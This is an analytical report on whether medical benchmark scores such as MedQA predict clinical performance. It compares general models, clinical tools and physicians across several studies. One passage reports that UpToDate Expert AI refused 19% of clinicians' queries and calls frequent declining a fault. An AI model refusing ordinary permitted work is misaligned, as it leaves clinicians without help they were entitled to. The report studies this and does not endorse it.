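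| Benchmark | Fall for MedGemma 4B | Fall for MedGemma 27B | Mean fall for the ten general models | Questions from this benchmark in MedGemma's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 42.4 points | 35.9 points | 26.6 points | 9,275 |
| MedMCQA | 40.4 points | 41.4 points | 34.6 points | 182,806 |
| MedBullets | 28.4 points | 32.3 points | 28.0 points | None listed |

On MedBullets, the 4B model's score fell by about as much as the general models' scores did. The MedGemma models stand out only on the two benchmarks whose training questions Google used. Practice on those questions, rather than medical training in general, probably raised their multiple-choice scores more than their ability to answer without options. But MedBullets has only 303 questions, so chance could account for some of the difference.

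Both MedGemma models also wrote out very little reasoning in free response, which could account for part of their fall.

There is also a puzzle about the starting score. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 85.6% for MedGemma 4B on MedQA, but Google reported 64.4%. For the 27B model, the figures are 92.0% and 87.7%. Nananukul and Kejriwal reached both models through an outside service that hosts them. Different prompts and longer reasoning may explain part of a 21-point difference, and the service may not have run exactly the model that Google tested. If Google's figure is the right starting point, MedGemma 4B fell by

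64.4 − 43.1 = 21.3 points

on MedQA, less than ten of the other eleven models. This mixes results from two tests, so it isn't a better estimate of the fall. But a claim that reverses when one score is replaced by the developer's own needs more evidence.

Giving MedGemma and Gemma 3 the same questions with and without answer choices, and the same amount of reasoning, would test whether medical training increases reliance on the choices. If it does, MedGemma's score should fall further than Gemma 3's when the choices are removed, even on benchmarks that Google didn't use for training.

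Multiple choice makes MedGemma look closer to the frontier, whatever the reason. On MedQA, MedGemma 27B was 2.7 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna with the choices and 20.4 points behind without them. Small models in general also lose ground when the choices are removed. The larger models' average lead grows from 10.1 to 13.4 points, but that growth disappears when Nananukul and Kejriwal measure the lead in odds. The gap between MedGemma and Luna grows by either measure. Luna's odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times MedGemma's with the choices and 2.5 times MedGemma's without them.

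### Clinical tools against general models

Doctors increasingly use commercial tools that combine a language model with a search of the medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 random MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. HealthBench is a set of health conversations in which graders check each answer against criteria agreed by doctors.

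| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini both outscored the two clinical tools on MedQA by statistically significant margins. Claude also scored higher than the tools, but its lead was not statistically significant. OpenEvidence missed about 52 questions, a month after its makers announced a perfect score on the USMLE.

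A revised version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 with newer general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the *Peer Review File* published by the journal, one referee objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models might have seen the questions in training, and that the study included no new questions to check this. The referee also noted that OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and another OpenAI model had come first.

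Contamination could raise the scores of medical tools as well as general models, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also built around language models that may have been trained on MedQA. But developers release new versions of general models more often, so recent tests have had more chances to enter their training data. This is a greater concern for HealthBench, which came out in 2025, than for MedQA.

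### One hundred questions from a hospital

Vishwanath and colleagues replied with a new test. They took 100 anonymous queries that clinicians had typed at work into a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. These queries could not have been in any model's public training data. Three physicians, randomly assigned from a group of twelve in the US, scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written it. This gave 1,800 assessments of six systems. The sixth system was the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

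| System | Average score | Queries refused | Comments on a safety-critical omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 3 |

The three general models led again, and all 12 physicians scored them higher overall than the clinical tools. The clinical tools did no better than Google's free summary. This result answers the contamination objection well, because memorised test questions can't explain a lead on private queries. It doesn't show how much contamination raised the MedQA scores, since a model can be better than its rivals and still have an inflated score.

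The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Vishwanath and colleagues stress that 89% to 95% of the scores were within one point of each other, but this is weak reassurance. The averages suggest that most scores were 3 or 4, and two physicians choosing randomly between those scores would always be within one point. The physicians agreed more on whether an answer was acceptable at all.

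Disagreement of this kind makes any single rating unreliable, but it largely averages out over the 300 assessments of each system. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the margin for the gap between two systems is

1.96 × √(0.8² / 300 + 0.8² / 300) ≈ 0.13

The smallest gap between a general model and a clinical tool was 0.28, which random disagreement is unlikely to explain. But a preference shared by most of the physicians, such as one for a certain style of answer, would not average out.

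Style probably did matter. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. OpenEvidence also had the most complaints about missing safety information (last column of the table), which suggests a further problem. However, comments were optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide. The physicians' direct flags for harmful or invented content did not differ significantly between the systems.

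UpToDate's score depends heavily on how the physicians treated refusals. If each refusal got the lowest score on every criterion, UpToDate's average for the queries it did answer would be

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 ≈ 3.68

which is as good as the general models. If refusals averaged 2, the figure would be about 3.44. The published exchange doesn't give the scores for refusals. A doctor who gets no answer hasn't been helped, but a tool that often declines to answer has a different fault from one that answers badly.

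The systems also worked under different conditions. Vishwanath and colleagues ran the general models through APIs, with fixed settings and web search on. The clinical tools have no API, so the researchers typed the queries into a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may affect the answers. A referee suggested matching the answers' length or format, but the researchers declined because doctors experience the format as part of the product. Keeping the format is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but a physician who knows OpenEvidence's layout might have recognised it despite the blinding.

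The general models also had a timing advantage on the public tests. The researchers updated them to versions available in February 2026, but apparently kept the clinical tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers from September and November 2025. With search on, a general model might also have found a MedQA question and its answer online. The hospital queries avoid both problems, since they weren't public and all the systems answered them in February 2026. But they may still be biased, because clinicians chose to put them to a GPT model and may have learned what such models answer well.

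None of these results isolates the effect of medical training. The companies don't disclose how their clinical tools work, and a tool might perform badly because its search finds the wrong articles or its underlying model is old. The study compares products, and the general models received better blinded ratings.

### A safety test with the opposite result

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that clinical tools did better than general models. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks across ten specialties, based on cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Experts supplied 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. These ratings let the researchers estimate how much harm would follow if a doctor did exactly what a system recommended.

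They tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the literature. The recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The clinical tools did better overall, but their advantage may be small. A referee for the *Nature Medicine* paper, citing an earlier version, noted that the best clinical tool had only very narrowly beaten the best general model.

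The two studies measure different things. At NYU Langone, physicians judged whole answers, including their readability, so a confusing answer lost marks even if its advice was right. NOHARM scores the recommended actions, so a badly organised answer can do well if it leaves out nothing important. A tool that searches clinical guidelines might be less likely to omit a step, but that doesn't explain why the physicians at NYU Langone complained about safety omissions more often for OpenEvidence than for any other system.

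NOHARM's result doesn't establish a benefit of medical fine-tuning either, because all four clinical tools also search for evidence. General models improved when several worked on a case together. Part of the clinical tools' lead may therefore come from search and repeated checking, which a developer could add to a general model without medical fine-tuning.

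## Do the scores predict how models do on clinical work?

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts results outside the test, which for MedQA means performance on clinical work. A MedQA score could predict how well a model does this work, so that a model with 95% on MedQA also gives good answers to patients and doctors. It could also predict how models rank, so that the better of two models on MedQA is also the better one in a clinic. The ranking can hold even if the level of performance doesn't, for example if every model scores 40 points lower on clinical work than on MedQA.

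High scores don't guarantee good results when members of the public consult a model. But some models with high exam scores have matched or beaten physicians at diagnosing written cases. There is much less evidence on whether models that score higher than others also do better at clinical work. That evidence suggests that large gaps on MedQA may persist in clinical work, while the small gaps between leading models mean little.

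### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

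When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using one. Both groups chose the right course of action about equally often, around 43% of the time.

The transcripts show where correct answers went missing:

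| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Roughly another 34 points were lost because participants left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants had little basis for choosing between them.

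Part of the fall may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions raised the chance of a match. Participants named only 1.33 on average.

Communication doesn't explain all the failures either. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. A model also gave conflicting advice to two participants who described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, telling one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

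Bean and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. This gave 30 pairs of scores, one for each combination of three models and ten scenarios. In all 30 pairs, the MedQA score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their score for the course of action. In several pairs, a model scored over 80% on the MedQA questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

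This is strong evidence that the level of a MedQA score doesn't carry over to people using a model. Bean and colleagues also found the two sets of scores largely uncorrelated, but this is harder to interpret. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (ten for the bleed around the brain and six for tinnitus, for example). A score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points, and random error that large hides correlations. With only three models, the comparison mainly tests whether a model's MedQA score on a topic predicts which scenarios people find difficult, rather than whether people would do better with a model that scores higher overall. The researchers also added this comparison after registering their plan for the study.

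The participants used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A cheaper test with simulated patients might not show whether they are. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results showed no relationship to those of real people on the same scenarios.

### Cases that unfold in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models directly, without members of the public using them. They gave the models the text of 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, one stage at a time. The models had to give a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far), then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. Many questions had several correct choices.

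*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

The 80% depends heavily on the scoring rule. A model failed a question unless it included every correct choice and no incorrect one. Suppose that a question has ten choices and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the rest. It will then get the whole question right only

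0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

of the time, and so fail on 80% of such questions. Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 90% and evidently gives partial credit. In their regression, accuracy was 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

The researchers switched off web search and left optional reasoning settings off, which may have made the models look worse than they are. On the other hand, the cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training. No physicians took the test, so we don't know whether they would also have found the early stages hardest. Rao and colleagues write that exam scores are inadequate for predicting how models will function in clinics, but they didn't test this, because they didn't give the models an exam.

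### Are practice tests simply harder?

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on licensing-style exams but 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The paper concludes that exam scores are a misleading sign of clinical readiness.

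The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they come from separate studies of different models and use different measures. HealthBench, for which the review gives 60%, awards points for meeting doctors' criteria, so 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. GPT-5 scored 97.0% on HealthBench in the test by Vishwanath and colleagues. A score can also be low because the benchmark's makers chose to write hard tasks. Without doctors' scores on the same tasks, a gap between 90% and 60% doesn't show that a model is worse at practice than at exams.

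A comparison within one study is more useful. The review cites one in which diagnostic accuracy was 82% on written case summaries and 62.7% in conversations with a patient over several turns. Bean and colleagues also found that models did worse when the information came out in conversation. Such comparisons are rare, and so are tests on real records. Gong and colleagues cite another review, which found that only 5% of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine used data from real patients.

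### o1 and physicians on the same emergency patients

Some of the best evidence that models can do more than pass exams comes from one of the studies that used real records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced internal medicine physicians read the same text from each patient's record at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other physicians graded the lists, which were all put in the same format, and could seldom tell which came from a model. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

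| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

By the time of admission, o1 had correctly diagnosed only two more patients than Physician 1, but it was ahead or level throughout. An earlier version, o1-preview, had scored 96% on MedQA, according to Gong and colleagues. At triage, o1 missed a third of the diagnoses, so its accuracy there was well below that exam score, though the physicians missed even more.

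Both o1 and the physicians did worst at the start of a case, when they had the least information, but o1's lead was largest then. So a model that gives weak differential diagnoses early in a case, as in the MSD Manual cases, can still do better than a doctor at that point.

The experiment is a limited test of clinical work. Nobody in it could examine a patient or ask a question. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains that the later records included the treating doctors' own assessments, so some of the reasoning was already in the text. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, rather than listing diagnoses.

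The team ran five other experiments, mostly with o1-preview. One of them produced the paper's most quoted result, which is probably also its least reliable. The model answered questions about how to manage five patients and got a median score of 89%, while physicians had scored 34% on the same cases in an earlier study.

allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter to *Science*, argues that the scoring rewards long lists. One question, about a patient who is losing weight, has 22 items worth 19 points, and an answer loses nothing for proposing needless tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A physician who names the three most useful tests can't get a high score, even if those are all the patient needs. The physicians had also answered for a different study with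 different graders.

This is a good reason not to read the 55-point gap as a measure of better judgement, but long lists probably don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4, which can also write long answers, scored only 42% on these cases. In the emergency department experiment, o1 and the physicians could each list at most five diagnoses, and o1 still did better at the first two points.

allenlimd also argues that the model's advantage shrinks or disappears when the scoring rewards focused judgement, and gives a set of six diagnostic cases as an example. On these, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than physicians who used ordinary references. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few cases its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 41 points. That is too wide to call the advantage small. Nobody has ever published these six cases, so o1-preview's median score of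 97% can't come from having memorised them.

Memory is a greater concern for another experiment, which used 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The model's list included the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference, but the percentages imply that only 34 cases were new. The gap therefore has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a substantial benefit from memory could have gone undetected.

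Doctors, like the public, can fail to benefit from a good model. GPT-4 alone had scored 92% on the six unpublished cases in an earlier study. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on them, hardly better than the 74% of physicians without it.

### A system that asks questions and orders tests

In those experiments, someone else had already collected the findings, but Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to collect them itself. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order. It revises its hypotheses as results come in and orders more tests if it needs them.

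Microsoft tested it on simulated patients based on 304 complex NEJM cases and on a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | |
| Physicians without references | 22% | |
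| Physicians, references not specified | | 47% |

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the 21 physicians in a previous version of the study had to work without textbooks or colleagues. Allowing references addressed part of this criticism and narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. But the physicians still worked alone, and Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists, who would normally handle cases this difficult.

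NEJM publishes such cases because they are unusual, so the physicians' 36% is a poor measure of how they treat ordinary patients. The cases are also public, and the models inside MAI-DxO may have seen some of them in training. The emergency cases are a fairer test of everyday diagnosis, and the system's lead on them was smaller but still 33 points.

MAI-DxO's results are evidence that language models can do more than answer exam questions, since the system had to decide what information it needed. But they don't show that a high MedQA score predicts this ability, because MAI-DxO organises its models' work in a particular way, and a model with the same score might do much worse without that structure. The simulation also didn't measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will interact with the system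 and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients.

### Does the ranking carry over?

To find out whether MedQA ranks models correctly for clinical work, researchers have to run the same models on both. They can then compare the two orders with a Spearman correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

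The five systems that Vishwanath and colleagues tested on MedQA and HealthBench make a small example. The three general models took the first three places in the same order on both, and the two clinical tools swapped fourth and fifth place. The sum of *d*² is therefore 2, and

correlation = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Two random orders of five systems would agree this well about 4% of the time. The order on private queries from clinicians was also close to the MedQA order, although the researchers were using newer general models by then. This agreement is the best sign that the MedQA ranking can carry over to clinical work, but most of it comes from the three general models beating the two clinical tools on every test.

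In other results, the models' ranking changes between tasks. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in the conversations Bean and colleagues studied, but least often when given the whole scenario. Its lead over GPT-4o in the conversations was 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 8.4, so chance could explain the reversal. In Medmarks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on the benchmarks scored by a program but not on the open-ended tasks.

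Rao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98, but it isn't evidence about MedQA. It compares accuracy on their 29 cases with PrIME-LLM, a new score that they calculated from the same answers. PrIME-LLM plots a model's accuracy in five areas as a five-sided shape and measures its area. If the five accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

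For a model that is equally accurate in every area, the new score is its accuracy squared, so 81% becomes 0.66 and 90% becomes 0.81. The new score therefore spreads the models further apart but ranks them in almost the same order as accuracy does.

Among the leading models, MedQA could hardly predict a ranking even if it measured exactly the right ability. Chance in the choice of questions limits how strongly its scores can correlate with anything else:

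highest possible correlation = √(*true variance* / (*true variance* + *error variance*))

Suppose that the true abilities of a group of leading models have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the MedQA scale. The error in a score near 95% has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the correlation can't be expected to exceed

√(0.5² / (0.5² + 0.6²)) ≈ 0.64

For a group of weak to strong models whose scores have a standard deviation of eight points, the limit is above 0.99. (Models that answer the same questions share some of the error, so the limit for the leading models is probably a little higher than 0.64.) A published correlation therefore means little unless readers know how widely the models' scores varied.

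A suite that gives many models the same varied tasks is the best place to look for such correlations. MedHELM, from Stanford, includes MedQA and tasks closer to clinical work, such as writing notes. Anyone can compare how its models rank on MedQA with how they rank on the other tasks. A correlation across a dozen or more models would be better evidence than the five systems above, provided the models differ widely in ability.

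### New exam questions on demand

Another approach is to keep the exam but replace its questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, in which six frontier models write, check and take the test. Each model writes very difficult five-choice questions, each with an answer key and an explanation, spread over the medical specialties in proportion to the number of US physicians in each. All six models then judge every question. A question stays only if at least four models find it logically sound and at least four rate its medical accuracy at 3 or more out of 5. The process continues until each model has contributed 50 questions, and then every model answers all 300. Researchers can repeat the process whenever they want a new test.

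This removes the simplest form of exposure. Prem and colleagues compared the 300 questions with 206,578 public items, including MedQA's, and found no copies or near-copies. But they searched for shared wording, so they would have missed a familiar case described in new words. This gap matters because a model may well write its questions by varying ones it saw in training.

MedEvalArena still has the problems of format, because the models choose from a list, which helps them. Language models wrote the distractors, so these may contain the same kind of cues as the Glianorex questions. The checking may also make the test easier for these six models. If most of them disagree with a key, they will probably reject the question, even if the key is right. The models averaged 98.3% on the 79 questions that all six judges gave the top rating for accuracy, compared with about 88% on the whole test.

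| Model | Correct answers | Share of its own questions that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.3% | 46.0% |
| Grok 4 | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 87.0% | 92.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85.7% | 63.8% |

The differences in correct answers were not statistically significant, so this order can't confirm or contradict the order on MedQA. Prem and colleagues don't report a correlation with MedQA either. They estimate that detecting a three-point difference between models would take about 2,900 questions.

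The models differed far more in how well they wrote questions. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with six models. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing a sound question may test medical reasoning better than answering one, because the writer has to build a consistent case with a single defensible answer. That is plausible, but the same six models judged the questions, and nobody has yet compared how well models write questions with how they perform on patients.
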